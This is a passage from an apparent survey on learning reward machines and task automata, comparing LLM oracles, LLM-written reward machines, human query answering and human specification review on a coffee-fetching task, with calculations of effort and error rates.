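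In a printed sample of seven answers, from a run without the "unsure" option, the model usually checked one rule and then stopped. Five answers are plainly right. The other two concern a robot that charges first and gets wet afterwards. Read literally, the third rule in the description forbids this, because a robot that ever visits water must visit a drying tile before charging. The paper's summary of the rule allows it, since the robot doesn't charge again after getting wet. The model answered "yes" both times without considering the rule. None of the seven sequences has water followed by charging, which is the case the rule is meant for, so the sample doesn't test whether the model understood it.

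### Judging a whole task or a single feature

In 2026, Parac and Ardon tested two ways of using Gemma-4-31B, an open model that handles text and images, to produce rewards for agents. In the first, the model judges from the images whether the agent has completed the whole task, which is much like answering a membership query about a recorded episode. In the second, the model only identifies which features hold in each image, and a reward machine written by an expert keeps track of the task. They trained agents on the rewards from each set-up, using four tasks in each of three domains.

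| Domain | Success when the model judges the whole task | Success when the model labels features |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with coloured shapes | 0–15% | 95–100% |
| Robot arm with drawer, window and cube | 0–73% | 53–98% |
| Collecting objects in 3D | 18–44% | 56–93% |

Labelling features was better on all 12 tasks. The table probably exaggerates the difference in the model's accuracy, because the reward machine also rewards the agent for intermediate steps. Still, a learner that needs reliable answers has reason to ask the model only about single features and use an automaton to track the order of events.

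### From a description to a reward machine

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also tried asking for a complete automaton, and got structures that looked random and had little to do with the task. Later models do much better. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, to write reward machines for most of their experiments. A person describes the environment and the goal, and the model proposes a machine. A second model criticises the proposal, and the first revises it, for several rounds. A person can take over the critic's role in any round. For a task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the result was:

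| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | Agent has the key | u1 | 0.2 |
| u1 | Door is open | u2 | 0.3 |
| u1 | Agent no longer has the key | u0 | −0.2 |
| u2 | Agent is at the goal | u3 | 1.0 |

The penalty in the third row stops the agent from profiting by picking up and dropping the key again and again.

The model also writes the labelling function as Python code that checks for each event. For each state, it writes a short instruction, such as "pick up a blue key". A program turns each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar instructions. The agent's policy receives this embedding instead of the name of the state. An agent that has learnt to pick up a blue key in one task can then reuse that behaviour in another task whose machine has a similar instruction.

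The experiments covered four kinds of environment, with results averaged over three runs:

- In MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles with keys and doors, the agent earned almost the full reward on three hard tasks. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent, one with a bonus for exploration and a language model that chose the actions itself all made no progress.
- In Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft, the agent learnt to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. The same agent without a reward machine hardly got anywhere.
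- In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, success rates were higher on most tasks than with a reward only at the end.
- In XLand-MiniGrid, which generates tasks from formal rules, a single agent learnt ten tasks at once. In a demonstration, an agent also solved a new task made up of familiar sub-tasks without further training.

None of the agents used for comparison had a handwritten reward machine, so the results show that rewards for intermediate steps help a great deal, but not whether GPT-4o's machines are as good as an expert's.

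### How often the machine is right

To measure correctness, Creus Castanver and colleagues had various open models write machines, code and instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B, from 2025, was among the best. But another model from the Qwen3 family judged the results, and no person checked any of them. A judge may overlook mistakes it would make itself, and models from the same family may well make similar mistakes.

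For the other environments, the paper reports that people stepped in for three of the six entries it lists. In one MiniGrid task, the machine had no transition for an agent that drops its key, and a person pointed this out. In another, the rewards were too far apart, and a person suggested paying the agent for passing doors or entering new rooms. For Meta-World, a person rescaled the rewards because the robot learnt to grasp the object and then leave it where it was.

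People also missed errors. The printed machine for Craftium, which is listed as needing no correction, declares four states but uses five. It also attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to the transition from the first state to the second, which only wood can trigger, so as written it rewards the agent only for wood. But the agent learned the full sequence, so the program probably used a different version or didn't follow the text exactly.

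The printed Meta-World machine has a loophole even though a person had adjusted its rewards. The agent earns 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, but loses only 0.4 for letting go, which returns the machine to its initial state. The agent gains 0.2 each time it repeats these three steps, so after 15 repetitions it has 3.0, more than the 2.9 it receives for doing the task. Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that their extra rewards don't change which policy is best, provided that no such loop exists, and they state that all their machines meet this condition. The trained agents still succeeded on most tasks. A program could have found the loop by adding up the rewards along each cycle.

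Parac and Ardon used a stricter test, checking whether each generated machine treats every trace the same way as an expert's machine. Gemma-4-31B wrote an equivalent machine in 114 of 120 runs, ten for each of the 12 tasks. The other six machines were malformed, which a program can detect before training. When the model also received the expert's list of features, all 120 machines were equivalent. The agents in the training experiments used the expert's machines, so their success rates don't depend on the generated ones.

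The descriptions in this test were very explicit. One tells the agent to go to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one, which lists the automaton's steps in order. The result shows that a 2026 model can translate a precise description almost without error, but not what happens when the description leaves something out, as people's descriptions often do.

### Correcting a guess with counterexamples

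*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, June 2026) tests how a language model can improve an incorrect automaton. It reverses the roles, with the language model as the learner and a program as the teacher. The program is an exact equivalence oracle that compares the model's proposal with the target and returns up to 250 counterexamples per round, for up to 12 rounds. The model receives only labelled strings, with no description of the target.

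The targets are regular expressions, which describe the same languages as DFAs. The smallest automaton for each target has between three and nine states. The targets also differ in star depth, the number of repetitions nested inside one another. The expression a\*b, meaning any number of a's and then a b, has depth 1, and (a\*b)\*c has depth 2. The main model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. In the full method, it writes an explanation of what was wrong with its last proposal and retries if its new proposal doesn't fit the examples.

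| Star depth | Random examples only | With counterexamples | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |

Star depth predicted failure better than the number of states did. Tasks like the coffee task may therefore be easier, because any number of errands in a fixed order can be written with depth 1. The agent only repeats irrelevant steps between errands. Tasks with setbacks, such as losing a key and having to fetch it again, are most easily written with nested repetitions and may be harder.

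The low figure at depth 4 also depends on the model, since GPT-5.4 (2026) reached 85.7% at that depth with its highest reasoning setting. L* would learn any of these targets with certainty. Rivest and Schapire's version needs at most 292 membership queries and nine equivalence queries for nine states, three labels and counterexamples of up to 32 symbols. The language model made no membership queries, so the comparison with L* shows the value of membership queries.

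The program could also group similar counterexamples into a pattern, such as "S, any digit, #run", instead of listing separate strings. Liu and colleagues found that grouping raised the success rate at depth 2 from 47.6% to 85.7%. A reviewer who states a rule about the order of two errands gives the same kind of feedback but can make mistakes, which the program never did.

### What people still have to do

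Somebody has to write the description, and it often has to cover more than the goal. Parac and Ardon describe the physical constraints of each environment, for example that the robot can't open a drawer before unlocking it. In ARM-FM, the prompt that asks for the code lists the simulator's internal variables, such as whether a door is open. This makes labels easy to obtain in a simulator, but a robot in a real office has no such variables to read.

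Even the code can contain guesses. In one MiniGrid task, the function that detects whether the agent has entered the goal room tests whether it is in the five leftmost columns, and a comment describes this as an example check. The test may not work on every map, and a reviewer who looks only at the diagram can't see this because the diagram shows only the label "entered goal room".

A vision-language model removes the need for internal variables, but Parac and Ardon still need some correctly labelled episodes to estimate how often the model misses or falsely reports each feature. The agent uses these error rates to maintain a probability for each state of the reward machine. Somebody has to supply the correct labels, and the rates may no longer hold if the camera or lighting changes.

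### Are the mistakes independent?

Noise-tolerant learners need an assumption about how errors arise. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, model a language model as a teacher whose errors on membership queries are random but persistent. The teacher repeats the same wrong answer whenever a question is repeated, so asking again and taking the majority doesn't help. Their later paper, *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (2026), uses the same kind of teacher but assumes that its counterexamples are always valid, which isn't guaranteed if a language model has misunderstood the description.

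Persistence is a realistic assumption, and L\*LM enforces it by storing every answer. It is more doubtful that errors are random across different questions. If errors on different sequences were independent, a learner could ask about several sequences that depend on the same rule and take the majority answer. But if the model has misread the rule, all the answers may be wrong.

Suppose the description reads "fetch coffee, then climb the stairs", and the language model takes "then" to mean "immediately afterwards". It rejects every sequence with a carpet between the coffee and the stairs. Its answers are consistent with one another, and the automaton that fits them has three states, as many as the correct one. The only difference is that a carpet after the coffee returns the automaton to its initial state. The automaton's size therefore doesn't reveal the misreading, whereas an isolated wrong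 answer tends to make the learnt automaton suspiciously large.

The experiments with images provide some evidence that real errors cluster. In the robot-arm domain, agents that used the model's labels did as well as agents with perfect labels on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, they succeeded in 53% of episodes, compared with 97% for perfect labels. This was the only task that required the model to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, the features it labelled least reliably. Keeping a probability for each machine state didn't help by itself. Agents that did only this succeeded in 13% of episodes, compared with 16% for agents that trusted every label. Parac and Ardon reached 53% only with their full method, which also uses prior knowledge about which features are likely to hold in each machine state.

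Their calculation treats errors on different features as independent, and it updates the probabilities after every image. If a closed drawer looks open from the camera's position, the model may repeat the same mistake in dozens of images, and the agent would count each one as new evidence, as Prob-IRM does when a coffee detector keeps firing. The correction has to come from a source other than the model, such as a demonstration, a reward that contradicts the automaton, or a person who knows what the drawer looks like when closed.

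## Studies with people: how well they answer questions and check specifications

A person can correct a learner's mistakes only if she reads its questions and proposals accurately. Researchers have measured this accuracy mainly with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. For example, the formula F(coffee ∧ F stairs) means that the robot fetches coffee at some point and climbs the stairs at that moment or later. A program can translate such a formula into a task automaton, so checking a formula is similar to checking an automaton, although the two look very different.

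### Checking every plan that a specification allows

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check specifications for a simple game of capture the flag. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each participant judged a random half of 60 cases. Each case had a starting map and a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical conditions to rules about the order of events. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the specification wins, no plan can obey it, or some plan obeys it and still loses. They first answered practice questions with feedback, and they earned extra money for each correct answer in the test.

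The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

People also tended to approve specifications. More often than not, they correctly accepted valid ones but also wrongly accepted ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all plans. This is worrying because the main purpose of human review is to catch faulty specifications.

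Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so confidence was little help in telling good answers from bad ones. The 13 participants who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems) were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28).

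Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy. The length of the specification and the depth of its nesting had no significant effect either, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on longer and more deeply nested specifications. The text contained no unfamiliar symbols, so such symbols can't explain all the errors.

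The same paper reports a search of the literature from 2012 to 2022, which found 25 papers claiming that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Three cited social science research to support their approach, and none tested whether people other than the authors could interpret the specifications. Abate and colleagues make the same kind of claim when they say that a person can readily verify a learnt automaton.

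### Making people show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by making people work with a specification before judging it. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which a blue player must reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

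A control group only answered "valid" or "invalid". Two other groups also had to support their answers by drawing routes on the map that obeyed the specification. They had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program checked every route and rejected those that broke the specification.

| Group | Average score | Average time for the session |
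|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.453). With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points, but any benefit required roughly twice the time. The overall average of 65% was higher than the earlier study's 45%, but only 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to approve did not clearly reappear.

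In the group without checks, 34% of the routes people gave broke the specification they were supposed to obey. When the specification was faulty, routes given with wrong answers were more likely to obey it than routes given with right answers. Many of the people who wrongly approved it had found winning routes that it allowed, but such routes do not show whether it also allows losing ones. Others rightly rejected it but gave as proof a losing route that it did not allow.

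In automata learning terms, these last participants gave the right verdict but a false counterexample. A program can partly check such a counterexample by running it through the proposed automaton, much as Hurley and colleagues' program checked the routes. But it has to rely on the person to say whether the sequence completes the task.

A reviewer who is right 65% of the time also adds little to a good learner. Suppose a learner returns the correct automaton in nine runs out of ten, and the reviewer judges correct and faulty automata equally well. Her approval raises the probability that an automaton is correct from 90% to 94%. Her rejection lowers it only to 83%, so a designer who discards every automaton she rejects would mostly be discarding correct ones.

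### How people misread a formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, looked for the misunderstandings behind such errors. They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic in a talk, and neither the roboticist nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed. They tested people who had all already encountered linear temporal logic, which has no numerical conditions. In the first round, they collected questions that revealed misunderstandings. In later rounds, they gave the most productive questions to 57 students, 29 researchers and another 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

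| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |
| Decide whether one trace satisfies a formula | 12% showed a misunderstanding | 3% | 14% |

Writing a specification was by far the hardest task, which supports the case for learning specifications from examples. Judging a single trace was the easiest, though people have a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer correctly. Some of the errors in writing formulas came from ambiguous English sentences. In 18 answers, the first group of students wrote a correct formula for a reading that Greenman and colleagues hadn't intended. For example, "blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on at some point, or that it must first be off and then come on. A person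 who describes a task to a language model can create the same ambiguity.

Three misunderstandings bear directly on task specifications:

- Many people think that "x until y" allows y never to happen. In temporal logic, "no stairs until coffee" also requires the robot to fetch coffee eventually, so a robot that stands still forever breaks the rule. About half of the 57 students made this mistake when explaining formulas.
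- People leave out "always". The formula "if wet, then eventually dry" applies only to the first step of an episode, so a robot that gets wet at the second step never has to dry itself. This was the most common error in writing formulas.
- Some people assume that things stay as they are unless the formula mentions a change. A formula that says only that a light comes on at some point also allows it to go out again immediately.

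Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about single traces and found a weaker form of the pattern from their own experiment. In two of the three groups, participants had more trouble with traces that broke the formula than with traces that satisfied it. Judging one trace at a time therefore reduces errors but may not remove the tendency to approve.

Older studies of Z, another specification language, suggest that familiar words can mislead even trained readers. As Siu and colleagues recount, Vinter and colleagues found in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z often replaced logical reasoning with everyday rules of thumb, especially when a specification referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In a later study, students on a specification course correctly interpreted Z's symbols 89% of the time, logical implications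 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

### From formulas to state diagrams

The participants in these experiments read logical formulas, and in the two games they judged the formulas against a goal that the researchers had set. Someone reviewing a learnt task automaton would look at a diagram with perhaps five states and judge it against her own task. None of the three experiments used state diagrams, so their error rates can't be transferred directly to this kind of review.

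A diagram is likely to be easier to check than a formula because a reader can start at the initial state and follow a sequence one label at a time, without keeping nested conditions or time limits in mind. A diagram also makes clear some of the points that people misread in formulas. For example, whether the robot may stand still forever depends on whether the initial state is accepting, and most diagrams mark accepting states with a double circle. People reviewing their own tasks also wouldn't have to work out from a map and a set of rules which plans win, which was the hardest part of the capture-the-flag experiment. The coffee automaton, with four edges, is simple compared with Siu and colleagues' specifications, which contained 17 to 49 symbols.

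But a reviewer with a diagram still has to think about all possible sequences. Tracing coffee, couch, TV, stairs to the accepting state checks only one of them. Many participants in the game apparently did the same, approving the specification after they found one winning plan. This check is particularly weak for a learnt automaton, because its errors usually occur only on sequences that the agent never tried, and the reviewer may not think of those either.

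People can misread the conventions of a diagram. The usual drawing of the coffee automaton leaves out the loops for irrelevant labels, and the reader is meant to assume that these labels leave the state unchanged. Under another common convention, a missing edge means the automaton rejects the sequence. A reader who assumes the second convention would conclude that the robot fails if it crosses a carpet between the coffee machine and the couch. The familiar names on the edges may also lead her to see what she expects. For example, she could easily overlook an edge by which a second coffee cancels the first, because it makes so little sense in an office.

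It is also unclear how much it helps a reviewer to have set the task herself. She knows what she wants in ordinary cases, but may never have decided whether the guest should get coffee before or after the TV goes on. Hurley and colleagues note that the rules of their game are probably better defined than real users' intentions. If so, a reviewer is partly deciding what she wants as she reviews, and there is no correct answer to compare her decisions with.

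The two teams that studied the games suggest ways to make checking easier, but neither tested them. Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is right, because then nobody can just approve them all. They also recommend showing example behaviour next to each specification. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program should find borderline cases and show them to the reviewer. They also suggest that people trained to look for loopholes, such as lawyers or forensic accountants, may be better reviewers than experts in logic.

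Several automata learners already produce suitable borderline cases, since they look for a sequence that two candidate automata classify differently. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses this approach for temporal logic, on the grounds that equivalence queries require expertise that many users lack. The user first labels two episodes. In the paper's example, picking up a parcel and then delivering it is right, while doing both in the same step is wrong. The user then labels further episodes that the learner's current formula classifies differently from other formulas that fit the answers so far. The user may also answer questions in ordinary language, but never has to approve a formula. Greenman and colleagues' results support this approach, since people were much better at judging single traces than at writing formulas.

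### Do people compare more reliably than they label?

Methods that learn from preferences assume that people find it easier to compare two attempts than to label one. Shah and colleagues state that people are relatively bad at answering membership queries and that comparisons are less prone to error. They cite three studies with human participants, none of which tested membership queries.

The first study, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems. One learnt from five demonstrations, which the participant gave by steering the arm with a keyboard. The other learnt from one demonstration and 15 comparisons between pairs of movements. After watching the trained robots, participants rated the one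 trained with comparisons significantly better at the task, and significantly more of them wanted to use that system again.

The experiment therefore compares demonstrations with a mixture of demonstrations and preferences, and it measures how satisfied people were with the result. It doesn't measure how often they answered a comparison wrongly, and nobody had to label a movement as a success or a failure. Shah and colleagues also credit Palan and colleagues with saying that preferences are more accurate but less informative than membership queries, but Palan and colleagues wrote "less informative than demonstrations". *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a longer paper on the same method, describes the same 15 participants, so it isn't independent confirmation.

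Much of the advantage probably arose because the arm was hard to control. Several participants complained about the keyboard, and the robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the goal. In several cases it had learnt to avoid the block so strongly that it stayed away when the block was closer than in training. Clumsy control would matter less in a demonstration of the coffee task, where the learner needs only the order of the errands, not the exact path between them.

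In the second study, *Beyond Likert ratings* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2021), 73 children aged five and six and 72 adults judged how trustworthy 30 faces looked. Half the participants rated each face on a five-point scale. The other half saw five faces at a time and picked the most and the least trustworthy. Everyone repeated the same task in a second session, usually within a few days. In both age groups, the people who picked faces were significantly more consistent between sessions than the people who used the scale.

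The comparison measures consistency rather than correctness, because there is no correct answer to how trustworthy a face looks. It also favours picking, because each face appeared in five sets but was rated only once on the scale, and a score based on five appearances tends to be more stable than a single judgement. When Burton and colleagues averaged the answers over the whole group, the adults' results were more reliable with the rating scale (0.98, where 1 is the maximum) than with picking (0.95).

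In the third study, *Pairwise Comparison Versus Likert Scale for Biomedical Image Assessment* (2015), Phelps, Naeger and colleagues made ten images by blurring a chest X-ray to different degrees. Readers judged the sharpness of the images with a rating scale and by comparing them in pairs. The task has a correct order because the researchers set the amount of blur, but sharpness is a matter of degree and readers can see it at a glance.

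Rating scales are difficult because people have to remember what each score meant. Someone who gives one face a 4 has to apply the same standard to the next. Most membership queries don't have this problem. To decide whether the sequence coffee, couch, stairs completes the task, a person only has to notice that the TV is missing. The findings are more relevant when success is a matter of degree. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, a car has to learn what distance from other vehicles its user finds comfortable. A yes-or-no label requires the user to keep a threshold in mind, while a comparison doesn't.

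For errands in a fixed order, comparisons may produce more errors than labels, because under REMAP's rules a person has to judge both sequences correctly. If she misjudges 5% of single sequences and her mistakes are independent, almost 10% of her comparisons will be wrong, even if she never gives credit for partial progress. This would be easy to test by asking one group of people to label sequences of errands and another to compare them.

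### Time and workload

The human studies also give some idea of how long people need. The last column divides the reported time by the number of items.

| Study | What people did | Reported time | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenman and colleagues, students in a written survey | 19 questions about formulas and traces | Median of 93 minutes, including idle time | About 5 minutes |
| Greenman and colleagues, students thinking aloud | 19 similar questions | A session of 25 minutes | About 80 seconds |
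| Hurley and colleagues, answers only | Judged 10 specifications | 20 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Hurley and colleagues, with routes | Judged 10 specifications | 36 to 40 minutes | About 4 minutes |
| Palan and colleagues | 1 demonstration and 15 comparisons | About 30 minutes | Just under 2 minutes |

These figures are rough. Hurley and colleagues' times may include the tutorial, in which case the judgements themselves took less time. The difference between Greenman and colleagues' two groups of students shows how much the setting matters. One group wrote their answers alone, wherever they liked, while the other spoke to a researcher in a scheduled session.

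Participants in the robot experiment spent much of their time waiting. The program needed about 45 seconds to compute each pair of movements, or about 11 minutes for 15 comparisons. Several participants complained about the delay, and one found it hard to tell what a comparison was about. This may explain why participants did not find the system with comparisons significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though they had to steer the arm only once instead of five times. Palan and colleagues chose the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons so that a simulated user would teach both systems about equally well. In that simulation, 15 comparisons replaced four demonstrations, or nearly four comparisons per demonstration.

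People also lose attention during long sessions. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight participants from their main analysis because they had evidently given up on the task. Four of them were among the 17 people in the control group, who could click through the questions without drawing anything. Across the experiment, fourteen participants said they found the work confusing or frustrating. Eight of them had drawn routes without feedback, and only one had drawn routes that a program checked, although that group spent the most time on the task. Immediate feedback may therefore make a long series of questions more bearable, even if it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

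None of these experiments timed yes-or-no answers about sequences of errands. Such answers could be much faster than judging a formula if the person only has to read a list of four or five words. If she has to watch a recording of the robot instead, answering takes at least as long as the recording. A 140-step episode, as long as those in Abate and colleagues' largest test, takes more than two minutes to watch at one step per second.

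## What each form of human input costs on one task

Researchers tested these methods on different tasks, so their reported figures can't be compared directly. This section compares the methods on the coffee task, which has four errands and five states. In an experiment by Abate and colleagues, the agent needed 2,000 episodes of 140 steps to learn the task's automaton without asking anybody a question. The effort of answering questions has to be calculated. Figures called measured come from experiments, and all others are calculations. Times assume that a person takes ten seconds to read a short list of errands and judge it, which is a guess.

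### Counting the questions

The task has six labels, one for each of the five features and one for a bare cell. With Rivest and Schapire's improvement, the L* table has one prefix per state and at most five suffixes. It therefore has at most

(5 + 5 · 6) · 5 = 175

cells, which a person could fill in 29 minutes. If several features can occur in the same cell, any subset of the five can be a label. There are then 32 labels, and the limit rises to (5 + 5 · 32) · 5 = 825 cells, or about 2.3 hours.

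A helpful teacher can reduce the number of queries. If she answers the first equivalence query with the shortest counterexample, which is coffee, couch, TV, stairs, L* needs only four suffixes: the empty one, "stairs", "TV, stairs" and "couch, TV, stairs". Many cells in its table stand for the same sequence, because coffee followed by "couch, TV, stairs" is the same as coffee and couch followed by "TV, stairs". This leaves 109 different membership queries (18 minutes) and 2 equivalence queries. If she also tells the learner that bare cells never matter, 89 membership queries remain.

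Checking the hypotheses takes longer than building them. L* makes at most five equivalence queries on this task. If random tests replace them, with ε and δ both at 5%, the sampling formula requires up to

74 + 88 + 102 + 116 + 130 = 510

labelled sequences. That is another 85 minutes, so the worst case is 685 answers and 1.9 hours.

Asking for preferences saves the person little work on this task. At the rate that *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* measured in simulated runs of REMAP, 175 sequences take about 191 comparisons, and the person must read two sequences for each comparison. REMAP may also make six equivalence queries instead of five. Random tests would then need up to 654 labelled sequences, and comparisons can't replace any of these labels.

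### The chance that every answer is right

If one wrong answer spoils the run and errors are independent, a person who answers each query correctly with probability p has a p¹⁷⁵ chance of completing all 175 queries without spoiling the run. That chance is about 3% at 98% accuracy and 42% at 99.5%. With the helpful teacher's 109 queries, it rises to 11% and 58%. A 95% chance of answering all 175 correctly requires 99.97% accuracy.

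Even with an error rate of 3%, the chance of getting all 175 answers right would be 0.5%. The closest human data come from Greenman and colleagues, who asked people whether a single trace satisfied a formula. Their participants already knew temporal logic, and Siu and colleagues point out that the students' course had primed them to think about formal logic. Untrained people might therefore do worse, although a list of errands is much easier to read than a formula.

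If the errors are occasional slips, repeating the questions corrects most of them with a moderate number of extra answers. At 98% accuracy, asking each question until two answers agree takes about 357 answers in total and raises the chance of a perfect table from 3% to 81%. Waiting for three matching answers takes about 536 and raises the chance to 99%.

Wrong answers also make the random tests less reliable. At 98% accuracy, a correct automaton has only a 7% chance of passing a round of 130 tests, because any wrong answer from the person looks like a counterexample. To catch these mistakes, the learner can repeat only the questions whose answers contradict its hypothesis, about three in this round. This misses any wrong answer that agrees with an incorrect hypothesis, but the other tests may still reveal the hypothesis's error.

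Repeating a question doesn't help when the person has misunderstood the task. Khmelnitsky (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, studied whether L* with random tests, learning from a faulty source, produces an automaton closer to the true one than the source's own answers are. L* did well when the errors were random, for example when the source gave the wrong verdict on a small random share of sequences. It did poorly when the errors were structured, as when the source mixed the true task with a second rule that involves counting.

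One wrong answer therefore need not ruin the result for a user who can accept an approximately correct automaton. But an automaton with one wrong edge may agree with the true one on most random sequences and still send the agent to the stairs without coffee. Shah and colleagues found that a noise-tolerant learner also needs extra answers to make up for the wrong ones.

### What an approval is worth

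A person who reviews the finished automaton checks 5 · 6 = 30 transitions and whether each of the five states is accepting. These 35 checks take about six minutes, far less time than answering the queries, but she may approve a faulty automaton.

Let π be the share of learnt automata that are correct, a the probability that she approves a correct one, and f the probability that she approves a faulty one. By Bayes' rule, an automaton that she has approved is correct with probability

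π · a / (π · a + (1 − π) · f).

The rates in the following table are illustrative, with a at 90%.

| Correct before the review | Correct after approval, f = 60% | f = 30% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 70% | 78% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

An inattentive reviewer adds little, however good the learner is. Participants who judged capture-the-flag specifications scored 45% and tended to approve them, which suggests that f may be well above 10%, though they judged formulas rather than diagrams.

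The value of f also varies widely between errors, because a missing requirement is harder to spot than a needless one. If the reviewer has forgotten the requirement herself, f equals a, and her approval is no evidence that the error is absent. A second reviewer helps only if he overlooks different things. With π at 70% and f at 30%, one approval raises the probability to 88%. A second, independent approval raises it to 95%, but it stays at 88% if both reviewers miss the same errors.

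A program could make the review stricter by turning each transition into a question, such as "After coffee and the couch, does a carpet change what is left to do?" A person who answers correctly 98% of the time would have a 98% chance of catching any single wrong transition. She would also raise at least one false alarm on about half of all correct automata, but repeating the disputed questions would settle most of these. This review requires 35 judgements, compared with 109 or more for L*, because the learner has already proposed the states. It would need to be tested with people, who may find it harder to reason about "what is left to do" than to judge a complete list of errands.

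### Rewards and labels

The 2,000 episodes require human effort unless the environment supplies the reward. Judging every episode from a short written summary would take a person 5.6 hours, and watching the recordings at one step per second would take 78 hours. A customer who can recognize a finished job would therefore spend much less time answering L*'s queries than judging the agent's random attempts.

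Most comparisons also leave out the labelling function. Labelling the 25 cells of the five-by-five grid takes a person about four minutes. A robot with a camera needs detectors instead. Prob-IRM trained its classifiers on correctly labelled observations from 1,000 random episodes. At 140 steps each, these would contain 140,000 observations. A person who labelled only one in a hundred would still have to check 1,400 images for five features each, which is more work than answering all 685 questions that L* requires.

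Methods differ in when they need feature detectors. A person can answer "Does coffee, couch, stairs complete the task?" without any detectors, because the question uses only the names of the features. The robot needs detectors later to carry out the task, but their errors can't affect what it has already learnt. An agent that learns from episodes needs detectors during learning, so errors from a faulty coffee detector can end up in the automaton.

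Shehab and colleagues' method needs no labels but requires knowledge of an expert's behaviour. In a warehouse task, where a robot carries goods between two places and avoids a danger zone, more than 150,000 candidate machines fitted the expert's behaviour after paths of up to three steps. With a sample of 100 candidates, the learner found the right machine in all 15 measured trials by a path length of 12. By then it could have looked up the expert's behaviour for 2,250 pairs of paths. A program can look up this behaviour instantly, but a human expert would have to demonstrate what she does after each path, probably many times.

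### The methods side by side

In the table, C marks a calculation for the coffee task and M marks a measurement. Every method also needs a labelling function before the agent can act on the automaton. This function requires 25 labels in the grid (C) and possibly thousands for a camera (C).

| Method | Human effort | Episodes | Guarantee and its assumptions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
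| Learning from episodes, then one review | 35 checks, 6 minutes (C) | 2,000 (M) | The reachable part of the automaton, given enough data and the best-fitting model; none for the review | The reviewer approves an automaton that lacks a requirement |
| Queries to the environment | No answers, if the reward is automatic | 425 to 1,000 on other tasks with four or five steps (M); 87,500 if each of 175 answers took 500 episodes (C) | An optimal policy in the end, if episodes are extremely long | The learner takes an impossible sequence for a failure and adds the floor plan to the task |
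| Queries to a person | Up to 175 answers and 510 random tests, 1.9 hours (C) | None | At most 5% of sampled sequences misjudged, with 95% confidence, if every answer is right | One misunderstanding changes the task |
| Preferences | About 191 comparisons and up to 654 random tests (C) | None | The same, if preferences are also consistent and treat all failures alike | The person gives credit for partial progress |
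| Language model as oracle | One written description | None; two demonstrations in the L\*LM experiments | None, unless the model's errors meet strong assumptions | The model misreads a rule and gives consistent wrong answers |

Review is quick, but it relies on the person noticing an error. Queries direct her attention to particular sequences, but most of them are routine. Many of the 109 sequences in the helpful teacher's table differ from others only in an extra carpet or bare cell, which she has already dismissed several times.

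Spot checks can't practically establish that a language model's answers are accurate enough for L* either. If a person checks 30 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes, she can only be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that the model reaches the 99.97% accuracy L* needs for 175 answers, she would have to check roughly 10,000 answers without finding an error.

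### Asking only where candidates disagree

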